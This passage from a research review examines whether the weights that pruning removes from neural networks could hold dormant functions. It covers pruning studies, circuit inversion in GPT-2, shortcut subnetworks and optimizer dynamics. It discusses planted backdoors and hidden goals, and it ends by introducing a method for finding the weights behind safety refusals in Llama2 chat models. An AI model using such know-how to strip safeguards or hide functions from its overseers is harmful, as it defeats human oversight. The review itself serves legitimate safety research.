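Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, examined how pruning affects image classifiers beyond their overall accuracy. Their largest experiment used ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They deleted the smallest weights in stages during training until 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% were gone, and they trained 30 networks at each level. For each of the 1,000 classes, they tested whether accuracy had changed differently from overall accuracy. For each test image, they compared the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks with the most common answer among the unpruned ones.

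| Change to the network | Accuracy | Classes out of line with the overall change | Images whose usual answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Weights rounded to 16 bits, none removed | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |

The 30% row is very weak evidence that pruning had an effect. The test for each class has a false positive rate of about 5%, so about 50 classes should be flagged even if pruning did nothing. Rounding to 16 bits barely alters a network, yet it changed the usual answer on more images than 30% pruning did. Perhaps 2,000 images are such close calls that any two groups of networks will give different usual answers on them.

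Removing 90% of the weights had a much larger effect. Accuracy fell by only four points, but the most common answer among 30 networks changed on a tenth of the images. Taking the most common answer cancels most of the random variation between networks, so such variation is unlikely to explain all of these changes. The classes that lost accuracy also lost much more on average than the others gained.

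The images whose classifications changed after pruning were already hard. The unpruned networks got about 40% of them right, compared with 77% of the whole test set. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 images without telling them which had changed. About 44% of the changed images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. About 59% showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others, and 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9%. So on many of these images, whether an answer counted as correct was partly a matter of luck.

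Pruned networks were also less accurate on damaged images. At 90% sparsity, their accuracy was 40% lower than that of unpruned networks on images with shot noise, a kind of speckle, but only about 8% lower on images with altered brightness.

Hooker and colleagues suggest that unpruned networks use most of their capacity to represent unusual examples. This is close to the view that removable weights matter in ways the usual tests don't measure. But they compared separate groups of networks and pruned during training, so a pruned network may never have learned to classify the unusual examples. The study shows what a network with few weights fails to do, which is only indirect evidence of what the deleted weights would have done.

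The damage was much smaller on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. Even with 90% of the weights removed, accuracy changed disproportionately on two classes, and the most common prediction changed on about 2% of images. This agrees with Doimo and colleagues, who found spare copies in networks trained on CIFAR-10 but not in one trained on ImageNet.

### Disagreement in language models

Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on text in *As easy as PIE*. They trained BERT and a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, to sort reviews, news stories, paper abstracts and pairs of sentences. They applied eight pruning methods, two of which deleted weights at random, at five levels, with 30 networks for each combination.

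In one of the four tasks, the network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The table shows how often the pruned networks' usual answer on this task differed from the unpruned networks' usual answer. Both methods pruned in stages and retrained the network after each stage. The careful method kept the weights whose removal should affect the loss most.

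| Weights removed | BERT, careful | BERT, random | BiLSTM, careful | BiLSTM, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| 50% | 5% | 11% | 5% | 5% |
| 70% | 8% | 17% | 5% | 5% |
| 90% | 13% | 66% | 6% | 16% |
| 99% | 28% | 66% | 23% | 46% |

(The 66% presumably comes from networks so damaged that they give every pair the same answer, which would disagree with the intact network on about two thirds of pairs.)

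Careful and random deletion had the same effect on the BiLSTM up to 70%. Disagreement stayed at about 5% regardless of how many weights were deleted, which looks like the background disagreement on close calls in the ImageNet experiment. So most of the BiLSTM's weights were interchangeable, at least when the rest could retrain. BERT had much less spare capacity, and careful deletion caused disagreement only half as often as random deletion at 50% and 70%.

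In one pair of sentences, the first describes a woman painting a mural and the second states that a woman is painting. The unpruned networks correctly classified the second as following from the first, while the pruned networks labeled it a contradiction. On another pair, only the pruned networks were correct. The texts on which the pruned and unpruned networks disagreed tended to be longer and contain more difficult words.

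Tropeano and colleagues also report that accuracy falls much further on these texts than on the whole test. Part of this gap is expected, because they selected the texts on which the answers differed. They found that many of the disagreements were on the training examples with the most influence on learning, but they measured influence by how wrong the network is on an example early in training. The finding therefore roughly means that pruning affects the hard examples first. This fits a loss of ability better than the loss of some separate, hidden function.

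### Circuits that vanish and circuits that reverse

Both of those studies looked only at answers. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, examined the internal workings of GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They chose it because other researchers had already worked out how it completes sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to". The right answer is Anna, the name that appears only once. A circuit of 26 heads is mainly responsible for this completion. Some detect that Tom appears twice and steer attention away from his name, and a few "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output. Others make the right name less likely, and the circuit also includes the backup heads described earlier.

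Faumi and Sumanathilaka deleted 30%, 50% or 70% of the model's attention heads or of the neurons in its fully connected layers, without retraining it. They chose what to delete either by weight size or at random. On 300 sentences, they measured how far the model's score for the right name exceeded its score for the wrong one. Random guessing between the two names would be right half the time. They measured perplexity separately, on simple children's stories.

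| Deleted | Right name preferred | Average lead of the right name | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 2.94 | 11.5 |
| 30% of heads, by size | 51.4% | 0.20 | 23.4 |
| 30% of heads, at random | 36.4% | −0.71 | 140.1 |
| 30% of neurons, by size | 17.7% | −2.48 | 74.6 |
| 30% of neurons, at random | 35.6% | −0.90 | 102.1 |
| 50% of heads, by size | 45.7% | −0.20 | 41.2 |
| 70% of neurons, by size | 42.2% | −0.69 | 18,934 |

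In the first kind of failure, which Faumi and Sumanathilaka call *zeroing*, pruning removes the circuit. Deleting half of the heads, chosen by size, took out the name movers, the heads that counteract them, and their backups. Each group's contribution to the answer fell to exactly zero, leaving the model close to guessing.

In the other, *inversion*, the circuit is still there but works against the right answer. After 30% of the neurons were pruned by size, all 26 heads remained intact, but the name movers' contribution to the right name fell from +3.58 to −1.10. One of them gave 65% of its attention to the wrong name and 5% to the right one. Faumi and Sumanathilaka's explanation is that name movers copy whichever name the earlier layers point them to, and the damaged layers pointed to the wrong one. The model preferred the right name only 17.7% of the time, so always choosing the opposite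 answer would be right 82% of the time, which means the model still distinguished the names. When 70% of the neurons were removed, this signal faded too, and the model's answers moved back towards chance.

Perplexity at least doubled in every case, so neither deletion removed surplus capacity. The outputs were visibly worse, so an ordinary test would have caught the damage but not ranked it correctly. The inverted model had lower perplexity than the model that had lost 30% of its heads at random, but it did much worse on names. An engineer who only checked that the circuit's heads were still in place would have found nothing wrong.

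The details are uncertain because Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe deleting the neurons with the smallest input weights but explain the inversion as if they had deleted the largest. They also used only one random seed and one small model. Which parts matter depends on the task. In a second test, the model had to complete a range of years with an end year later than the start year. The fully connected layers do most of the calculation in this task, and deleting 30% of the neurons by size cut accuracy from 94% to 0.2%, while deleting 30% of the heads by size left it at 66%.

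Inversion matters for the question of hidden goals because it produces a consistent new behaviour that the intact model did not store anywhere. The preference for the wrong name arose when a working part received bad input. So if a pruned model starts behaving oddly, that alone doesn't show that pruning uncovered a dormant function. The backup heads' contribution also changed sign along with that of the name movers, from +0.43 to −0.51. A backup can replace a lost part, but it offers no protection when it receives the same damaged signal as the original.

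### Pruned networks that do better on shifted data

Pruning doesn't always make a network more fragile. In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) pruned five image classifiers with six methods, removing 50% to 95% of the weights. They trained the classifiers on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of damage, including blur, noise and simulated weather.

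Two traditional methods made the networks worse on damaged photographs, as Hooker and colleagues had found. One prunes a finished network once and briefly retrains it, and the other prunes gradually during training. Two methods related to lottery tickets gave moderate improvements on both ordinary and damaged photographs. The largest gains on damaged photographs came from methods that never train the weights and only choose which random ones to keep, although these sometimes did slightly worse on ordinary photographs.

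This result seems to contradict Hooker and colleagues, but most of the successful methods provide little evidence about what the deleted weights did. A network made by selecting random weights does not come from a trained network, so no learned functions could have been lost. One of the two ticket methods keeps its trained weights and repeats the full training schedule after each round of pruning. It improved the networks while brief retraining harmed them, so the amount and manner of retraining probably explain part of the difference. Diffenderfer and colleagues write that it remains unclear why only some methods help. Of the six methods, pruning a finished network once is the closest to simply deleting surplus weights, and it made the networks more fragile.

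*Evaluating Lottery Tickets Under Distributional Shifts* (2019) reports that tickets found on one kind of text do not completely overfit to it and can transfer to others. A sparse network can therefore generalize well, but this does not show whether it generalizes in the same way as the network it came from.

### Two solutions in one set of weights

Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, found a subnetwork that generalized better than its parent. They began with a reason to expect one. Suppose a classifier must give each picture one of two labels, written +1 and −1. One feature, the shape, always matches the label. Another 25 features depend on colour, and each matches the label in 90% of the training pictures but only in half of new ones. Compare a classifier that uses the shape with one that adds up the colours,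 giving both the same total of squared weights. The shape then has a weight of 1, and each colour has a weight of 1/5. In training, the average score for the right label is

shape: 1 × 1 = 1

colour: 25 × (0.9 − 0.1) × 1/5 = 4

The colour classifier makes fewer than one mistake in a million in training, and its margin over the wrong label is typically four times the shape classifier's. Gradient descent tends to favour a large margin, so it tends to favour colour. On new pictures, the colour classifier does no better than chance, while the shape classifier makes no mistakes. The shape classifier also needs only one weight, so limiting the number of weights would favour it. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for simple linear classifiers.

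They then tested real networks on coloured handwritten digits. In one training set, each digit always appeared in its own colour. In another, this was true of 90% of the pictures, and the rest had random colours. The test pictures all had random colours, so a network that used only colour would get about 10% of them right, while one that used shape could get nearly all of them right. Ordinary training reached 58%, so the network had learned to use shape but often went by colour when the two conflicted.

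Zhang and colleagues froze the trained weights and searched for a mask that would make the network recognize digits whatever their colour. The subnetwork they found did much better than the whole network on new pictures with random colours. A second search found a subnetwork that identifies the colour. This subnetwork covered more of the first layer than the digit subnetwork.

Both subnetworks use unchanged weights from the same trained network and differ only in which weights they leave out. They nearly always predict the same label on the training pictures, because each colour goes with one digit. When shown a 2 in the colour of a 4, one predicts 2 and the other predicts 4. The trained weights can therefore support two rules that give nearly the same labels on the training data, and which weights are deleted determines which rule the network follows.

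The colour weights are active on every picture, so they are neither idle nor dormant. On ordinary training pictures they look like duplicates of the shape weights, because either group can give the right answer. They are no longer duplicates when colour and shape indicate different answers. Whether weights count as duplicate or surplus therefore depends on the test, and testing only on ordinary pictures can't distinguish a spare copy from weights that follow a different rule.

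The search for the digit subnetwork may have built part of the digit solution itself, so it is unclear how much of it the trained network already contained. The search used randomly coloured pictures labelled by shape, which teach the difference between shape and colour. Zhou and colleagues also showed that a search over masks can make untrained weights recognize handwritten digits. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how much of the solution the search builds. The original network's 58% is good evidence that it had learned something about shape, but not that it contained a complete second solution.

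Zhang and colleagues also reset the subnetworks to their starting weights and retrained them on the biased pictures. A subnetwork chosen with extra information about the test pictures did better than the full network. Searching on the training data without that information also improved results. *Exploring Optimal Substructure for Out-of-distribution Generalization via Feature-targeted Model Pruning* (2022) reports 93.42% accuracy on the coloured digits with a method that removes the parts of the network that respond to misleading features.

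The pattern is similar in BERT. In *A Win-win Deal*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022) trained it on pairs of sentences in which heavy overlap of words usually meant that the second sentence followed from the first. That shortcut fails on a pair like "The judge thanked the clerk" and "The clerk thanked the judge". BERT did well on ordinary pairs and much worse on pairs built to defeat the shortcut. Liu and colleagues could remove up to 70% of its weights and keep 95% of its performance on ordinary pairs. Standard pruning, which used no information about the shortcut, slightly improved performance on the difficult pairs. When they also used difficult pairs to choose which weights to remove, they found subnetworks that relied on the shortcut almost not at all.

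A subnetwork that generalizes better may well exist, but ordinary pruning does little to favor it, because it scores about the same on ordinary data as one that relies on a shortcut. *Training Debiased Subnetworks With Contrastive Weight Pruning* (2023) makes this point and argues that finding the better subnetwork requires examples that break the shortcut, such as a cat in a desert. Those examples are hard to find if an engineer doesn't know what the shortcut is.

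Shortcuts aren't the only reason a network can have several candidates. *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* (2020) found several winning tickets in one network even with the starting weights held fixed. Equal accuracy on the usual test doesn't show whether these tickets are versions of one solution or would give different answers on other inputs.

### An experiment that could tell the kinds apart

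A better test would start with one finished network and delete weights without any retraining, since retraining can replace what the deletion removed. It would then compare the two networks' outputs directly. Right and wrong answers lose too much detail, so the comparison should use the probabilities that each network gives to every possible answer:

difference on one input = sum over answers of p × ln(p / q)

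Here p is the probability the intact network gives an answer, and q is the probability the pruned network gives it. The result is zero if the two agree exactly. If the intact network gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the pruned network gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the result is about 0.23, although both networks choose the same answer.

The experiment would go as follows.

1. Delete a set of weights that the usual pruning rule marks as removable, and check that the ordinary test score holds.
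2. Measure the difference on ordinary inputs and on inputs chosen to be unlike the training data, such as rare languages, damaged text, or cases in which two familiar cues conflict.
3. Repeat this many times with random deletions of the same size, spread over the layers in the same proportions.
4. Repeat it again with smaller random deletions that do as much damage on ordinary inputs as the pruning rule did.

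Random deletions are needed as a control because a network's top answer to a strange input often scores only slightly higher than the alternatives, so almost any damage will change some answers.

| Weights deleted | Answers changed on ordinary inputs | Answers changed on unusual inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, by the pruning rule | 1% | 12% |
| 20%, at random | 6% | 14% |
| 4%, at random | 1% | 2% |

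Although the pruning rule looks harmless compared with random deletions of equal size, the weights it removed were probably doing something specific to unusual inputs. The last row shows that when 1% of a network's answers to ordinary inputs change, only about 2% of its answers to unusual inputs should change. The pruning rule changed six times as many. If it had changed only 2%, the removed weights would more likely be idle or duplicate.

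Telling those two apart takes another step. Delete one group of weights, then another, then both together, and calculate

interaction = damage from both − damage from the first − damage from the second

Idle weights add nothing in any combination, so the result is zero. For duplicates the result is large, because either group can do the other's job, but removing both leaves nothing to do it. The mail filter's detector and its duplicate are an example. The two groups also need testing on unusual inputs, because Zhang and colleagues' colour and shape weights would look like duplicates on ordinary pictures.

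Setting neurons to zero during inversion can give later layers inputs that never occurred in training, and the resulting errors may look like the effects of a dormant function. Replacing each deleted neuron's output with its average value would reduce this problem.

Each study so far lacks part of this design. Tropeano and colleagues included random deletions but retrained the networks. Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not retrain, but their deletions also worsened the model's performance on ordinary text. Even the full experiment could find only functions that its unusual inputs happened to activate. Weights that support a dormant function with a narrow enough trigger would appear unused, unless the experimenters had planted the function and knew its trigger.

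## Whether spare weights can hold a second function, and whether training puts one there

Researchers have put second functions into spare weights on purpose, so we know it can be done. Most of these experiments come from continual learning, which tries to teach one network several tasks in a row. In ordinary training on a second task, gradient descent changes weights that the first task needs, and the network loses the first skill. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and some have tried to avoid it by giving each task its own part of the network.

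### Four tasks in one classifier

Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, did this with pruning. They started from VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and added tasks as follows.

1. Delete the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights in each layer, then retrain the rest briefly to recover the lost accuracy.
2. Freeze the surviving weights so that later training cannot change them.
3. Train the deleted weights, starting from zero, on a new task. The frozen weights still take part in the calculation, so the new task can use them.
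4. Delete the smallest 75% of the new weights, retrain and freeze what remains, and move on to the next task.

The new tasks were to tell apart 200 kinds of bird, 196 kinds of car and 102 kinds of flower. The table gives the share of pictures for which the network's first guess was wrong. For the second column, Mallya and Lazebnik left the ImageNet network unchanged and trained only a new output layer for each task.

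| Task | New output layer only | Packed into one network | A separate network for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.42% | 30.87% | 28.42% |
| Birds | 36.76% | 24.95% | 22.57% |
| Cars | 56.42% | 15.75% | 13.97% |
| Flowers | 20.50% | 9.75% | 8.65% |

Four tasks therefore fit into one network, with the error on each rising by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points. But each added task leaves fewer free weights for the next. When Mallya and Lazebnik deleted only half of the 134 million weights after ImageNet, 67 million were free. The first added task kept about 17 million of these and the next about 13 million, which left 37 million for the last. The error on cars was 16.0% when cars were the first task added and 19.9% when they were the last. VGG-16 has unusually large spare capacity, but the method also worked on DenseNet-121, which has only 8.6 million weights.

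The added tasks needed few new weights because they reused many weights from earlier tasks. Mallya and Lazebnik trained the network on cars and then deleted 90% of the new weights. The remaining 10% made up about 5% of the network, and after retraining the error rose only from 15.75% to 17.84%.

The network doesn't identify the task itself, though. Someone has to apply the mask for cars before it classifies a car, because the weights for later tasks would otherwise disturb the earlier ones. Mallya and Lazebnik also tried a version without masks, in which they freed whole filters and cut the connections from new filters to old ones. They could free only about 30% of the filters, nearly all of them in the fully connected layers, and could add only one task. The error on cars was then 34.78%, against 13.97% when they freed individual weights. A second function in an ordinary network faces this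 harder case of working without a mask, because all the weights are active at once.

### Thousands of tasks in one random network

In *Supermasks in Superposition*, Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) kept one random network frozen and learned a separate mask for each task. The five random numbers used earlier to approximate a weight of 0.46 (0.61, −0.34, 0.18, −0.75 and 0.40) show how one set of weights can serve two tasks. A mask that keeps the first three gives 0.45. If another task needs a weight of −0.5, its mask can keep the first, second and fourth, which add up to −0.48.

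One test split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 100 tasks of ten classes each. A single ResNet-50 with random weights and 100 masks classified 89.58% of the images correctly on average, compared with 92.55% for networks trained separately for each task. Another test used 2,500 tasks, each with the pixels of the MNIST digits scrambled in a different way. A small fully connected network learned all 2,500 without forgetting any.

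Wortsman and colleagues sometimes told the network which task it faced. When they didn't, a separate procedure chose the mask. It blended all the masks equally, ran the picture through the blended network and calculated which mask, if given slightly more influence, would increase the network's confidence in its answer fastest. One such calculation was often enough to find the right mask among 2,500. The procedure fails when the network is confident under the wrong mask, which Wortsman and colleagues saw on harder and less uniform problems.

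These experiments show that a large network has room for many functions, but in both, a designer supplied the labelled examples for each new task and the means of selecting it. The random network is the more extreme case, because all the information about the tasks is in the masks. In an ordinary network, other neurons would have to select the task, as the threshold of the mail filter's exception neuron does, and training would have to produce those neurons too.

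Spare capacity didn't protect earlier tasks when no one designed a way to keep the tasks separate. Wortsman and colleagues also trained a network on 20 tasks in turn without masks, each task with five classes and its own output layer. The network's accuracy across the tasks was 24.5%, compared with 20% for guessing. The same kind of network could do all 20 when each task had its own mask. Gradient descent changes whichever weights lower the current loss, and has no rule that directs new learning to weights the earlier tasks don't need.

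### Weights that the loss ignores

As with the mail filter's exception neuron, only weight decay acts on a separate function that never affects the training loss. With a step size, or learning rate, of η and a decay strength of λ, the share of each weight that remains after T steps is

(1 − ηλ)ᵀ ≈ e^(−ηλT)

Take a learning rate η of 0.0003 and a decay λ of 0.1. Each step then removes 0.003% of the weight.

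| Steps | Share of the weight left |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 74% |
| 23,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 5% |
| 200,000 | 0.25% |

The function fades faster than the weights that implement it. A neuron's effect depends on its input weights multiplied by its output weight, so if both have shrunk to 5% of their original size, the effect has shrunk to about 0.25% of its original size (ignoring the threshold). A function that helped early in training would fade at the same rate once it stopped helping.

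Engineers usually lower the learning rate during training, which slows the decay. If the rate falls steadily to zero over the 100,000 steps, its average is half as large and 22% of the weight remains. With no decay at all, ignored weights keep their random starting values, which are unlikely to perform a function together. The proofs about random networks showed that random weights contain subnetworks for nearly any task, but these perform the task only after someone deletes the weights around them.

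The number format also affects whether weight decay shrinks a weight. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculate that a BF16 weight changes only if the update is larger than roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. Decay removes about 1/33,000 of a weight per step in the example above, so if a network kept its weights only in BF16, rounding would cancel every step of decay. Developers commonly keep a 32-bit copy of the weights during training, in which the small steps add up.

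### Small and rare signals

The loss doesn't have to depend much on a weight to keep it alive. Nearly all large language models are trained with variants of Adam, a rule that divides each weight's slope by the slope's recent size:

change = η × m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the weight's slope, v is a running average of the squared slope, and ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. If the slope stays the same from step to step, m and √v are equal in size and nearly cancel. The table compares the resulting step with that of plain gradient descent, both as multiples of the learning rate.

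| Constant slope | Plain gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.99 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.50 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 0.0001 |

Miahi and Belilovsky point out that the size of an Adam step depends mainly on how the gradient varies over time. If the gradient keeps changing sign, Adam's running average of it, m, stays close to zero and the weight barely moves. A small gradient that stays steady moves the weight by nearly the full step size.

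Decay is weak by comparison. In the five language models Miahi and Belilovsky measured, the median weight magnitude was between 0.01 and 0.02. For a weight of 0.01, a decay of 0.1 subtracts 0.001η per step, which a steady slope of only 10⁻¹¹ is enough to offset.

Rare examples can do the same. Suppose a weight affects the loss on only one example, so its slope is exactly zero the rest of the time. In the settings that Miahi and Belilovsky list for several well-known language models, m keeps 90% of its old value at each step and v keeps 95%. If the example's slope is g, then m jumps to 0.1g and √v to about 0.22g, so the weight moves by 0.45η. Both averages then fade, m faster than √v, and the weight keeps moving in the same direction until it has moved about 5.8η in total, whatever the size of g. Weight decay needs about 5,800 steps to undo this, so one relevant example every 5,800 steps could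 hold the weight at 0.01.

Real weights rarely have a slope of exactly zero between such examples, and noise from unrelated text would mask part of the effect. Still, the calculation suggests that "no training signal" is a strict condition. Models learn from trillions of tokens, and a behaviour that matters only once in several thousand steps could persist without showing up in any ordinary test.

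Some newer optimizers behave differently. Muon, which developers increasingly use for large language models, calculates the update for a whole weight matrix at once and evens out the strength of its separate directions. Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, prove that this doesn't even out the updates of individual neurons. In the matrices that feed a fully connected layer, each row holds one neuron's input weights, and

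size of a neuron's update ≤ size of its slopes / strength of the matrix's weakest direction

If the weakest direction has a strength of 1 and a neuron's slopes have a size of 0.01, the neuron's update is at most 0.01. A typical neuron's update is about 0.5 in a layer with four times as many neurons as inputs. Dewulf and colleagues describe a loop in which a neuron with small updates contributes little to the output, so its slopes stay small. Under Muon, faint signals are therefore less likely to create a function in neurons that the rest of the network doesn't use.

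Weight decay doesn't wear away weights that also serve a useful function. But gradient descent adjusts them only for the useful function, so it may break the dormant one, as in the twenty tasks that Wortsman and colleagues trained in turn.

### Inactive neurons in trained language models

If training left many weights unused, trained models should contain many inactive neurons. Dewulf and colleagues looked for them in two open models trained with Muon. They counted a neuron as dead if its average activity was below 5% of the median for its layer and its share of the updates was below 1% of the average. Rnj-1, a model from EssentialAI with 8.3 billion weights, had 5,633 dead neurons out of 524,288, or about 1%. Most were in the early layers, and after layer ten fewer than 0.1% of neurons in any layer were dead.

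The other model, Laguna-XS.2, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights on any one token. In its first layer, which is an ordinary fully connected one, 2,341 of the 8,192 neurons (28.6%) were dead. Dewulf and colleagues found no such group of dead neurons in the later layers, which consist of small experts whose neurons all get updates of similar size under Muon.

In both models, more than 99% of the neurons that were dead on web text were also dead on code and on mathematics, as we would expect if they were idle. A neuron that responds only to a particular kind of ordinary text should have activated on one of the others, though a neuron with a narrower trigger might not. Dewulf and colleagues also trained models with 340 million weights using a corrected version of Muon that evens out the updates. The dead neurons disappeared and the models predicted new text better,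 so the neurons had been wasted capacity. They call their survey of the open models preliminary because it is hard to tell from a finished model whether a neuron is dead or represents something stable that no longer needs updating.

Only 1% of neurons in Rnj-1 are idle, far below the share of neurons or weights that engineers can often prune. The models and methods differ, but most of what pruning removes is probably active on ordinary text and either contributes little or shares its function with other parts of the network, so idle neurons can account for only a little of the prunable capacity.

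The number of inactive neurons also depends on the training recipe. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports on models trained with an L1 penalty, a training term that pushes neurons towards inactivity. At the recommended strength, more than 30% of the neurons in the fully connected layers never fired during a training step of about a million tokens. A million tokens is a short window for calling a neuron dead, because a neuron that fires about once in ten million tokens would be inactive in roughly nine steps out of ten.

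Other neurons look dead but sometimes activate. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) describes neurons that stayed silent across Wikipedia text, code and mathematics except at the first few positions of a text. Attention heads can also be active on some kinds of text and dormant on others. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) examines one such head in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) describes the same experiments and reports that switching off a head that is dormant on Wikipedia text leaves the loss there unchanged, but can have a different effect on text from GitHub, which is mostly code.

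Such parts are dormant by this report's definition, and an engineer who tested only on Wikipedia would prune the head. But the conditions that activate them are common in the training data, because every text has a beginning and the data includes a lot of code.

### How many weights later training changes

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and by reinforcement learning. This stage shapes much of the model's behavior. Reinforcement learning at first seemed to change only a small part of the network. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed. The figure was 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained for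 more than 8,000 steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the reinforcement learning with two methods, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. More than 90% of the final weights matched those from the full training, and test scores were as good or better. They concluded that the rest of the weights are effectively inert during this kind of training.

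Later work attributed much of this to rounding. Mukherjee and colleagues had treated two weights as equal if they differed by less than 0.00001, but in BF16 the gap between neighbouring values depends on the size of the weight, so a fixed tolerance can hide real changes to small weights. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the stored values exactly and found 36% to 92% unchanged after reinforcement learning, against 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate removed most of the difference.

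Miahi and Belilovsky tracked weight changes between training steps in models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% of the BF16 values stayed the same. Reinforcement learning uses very small learning rates, around 0.000003. A weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004 before its BF16 value changes, which takes about 13 full steps in one direction. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) confirms this on Qwen3-30B-A3B. In one run, 99.4% of the weights were unchanged after rounding, but only 0.54% were unchanged at full precision.

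Rounding doesn't explain where the visible changes occur. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different teams had trained from the same starting model with different data and methods. In a middle layer, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, against about 43% expected by chance. The overlap disappeared when they rewrote the starting weights in a different but equivalent form, so it comes from how the pretrained model happens to store information. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the changes point in different directions from run to run. The two findings are compatible, since separate runs can adjust the same weights differently.

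In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues let reinforcement learning change only small weights that lie outside the strongest patterns in each matrix, and training went almost as it did when every weight could change. Training did worst when it could change only the weights that carry those patterns. Deleting the smallest weights might therefore remove some of what reinforcement learning added. This is the best evidence here that training puts new behaviour into weights that look expendable, although it does so in response to a reward.

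Training a new behaviour may not require changing any particular weights. Adewuyi (2025), in *Beyond the Lottery Ticket*, used reinforcement learning to teach an alphabetical sorting task to a model with 494 million weights, changing only a random 1% of them. Three different random choices each did as well as training the whole model, once he raised the learning rate by a factor of 50 to 100. This is a blog post about one small model and one simple task, and he calls the results preliminary. The other 99% of the weights still took part in every calculation, so the changes to the 1% drew on abilities the model already had, much as the car-classification task in PackNet relied on weights trained on ImageNet.

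The weights that reinforcement learning leaves unchanged are not necessarily spare, since some may be essential to the model's grammar. But these studies do show that reinforcement learning disturbs little of what is already in the network. Miahi and Belilovsky used no weight decay. Even with a decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.000003, a weight that received no other updates would shrink by only 0.3% over 10,000 steps. Reinforcement learning would probably preserve any dormant function left by pretraining, unless some of the new examples activated it or training changed weights that it shares with other functions.

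### Separate and shared functions

Whether the surplus could hold a dormant function therefore depends on which weights the function uses and on what training data it had.

| Weights the function uses | Examples in training that use it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own | none | never forms; decay shrinks the weights, or they keep random values |
| Only its own | a few | can form and persist, especially under Adam |
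| Mostly shared, a few of its own | a few | can form with very few extra weights |
| All shared | none needed | comes with the useful function and lasts as long as the shared weights keep their values |

In the first row, surplus capacity is harmless because gradient descent would not build a complete second function in unused weights when the training data contains nothing about it. Worries about spare capacity seem to be about this case.

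The second row is possible, but the function would then come from examples in the training data. Somebody may have planted them, as in a backdoor, or they may have been there by accident. Either way, the examples matter more than the size of the surplus. The third row needs even less room. Cars needed about 5% of VGG-16, and in Adewuyi's experiments, training 0.1% of the weights, chosen by their importance to the task, also came close to the results of full training. Even a network with very little surplus could have that much to spare.

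The function in the last row doesn't use spare weights. If the mail filter had only its detector, it would flag links from friends, and no separate weight would be responsible for the mistake. The colour rule in Zhang and colleagues' digit classifier is a larger example, because its weights were useful on almost every training picture. Pruning that preserves the network's ordinary behaviour would tend to keep such a rule, and a smaller network trained on the same pictures could learn it just as well.

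## Whether goals and other traits need spare capacity

Like the colour rule, the traits people care about in language models, such as refusing harmful requests, might need no spare weights, or they might depend on weights that can be removed without lowering scores on ordinary tests. Researchers have located a few such traits, and have planted others and then pruned the model. None of these traits is a long-term goal, but the experiments give some idea of how much of a network has to change before a model uses its existing abilities differently. A model's goal-relevant structure is the part of its weights that determines which outcomes it pursues, as distinct from how well it pursues them.

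### The weights behind refusals

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary skills. They used Llama2-7B-chat and Llama2-13B-chat, two chat models from Meta with extensive safety training, and scored every weight by

score = average over examples of |weight × slope of the loss|

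This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. Le Cun and colleagues could ignore the slope because it averages to zero over the training examples once training has converged. Wei and colleagues take the slope's absolute value on each example before averaging, so positive and negative slopes don't cancel.

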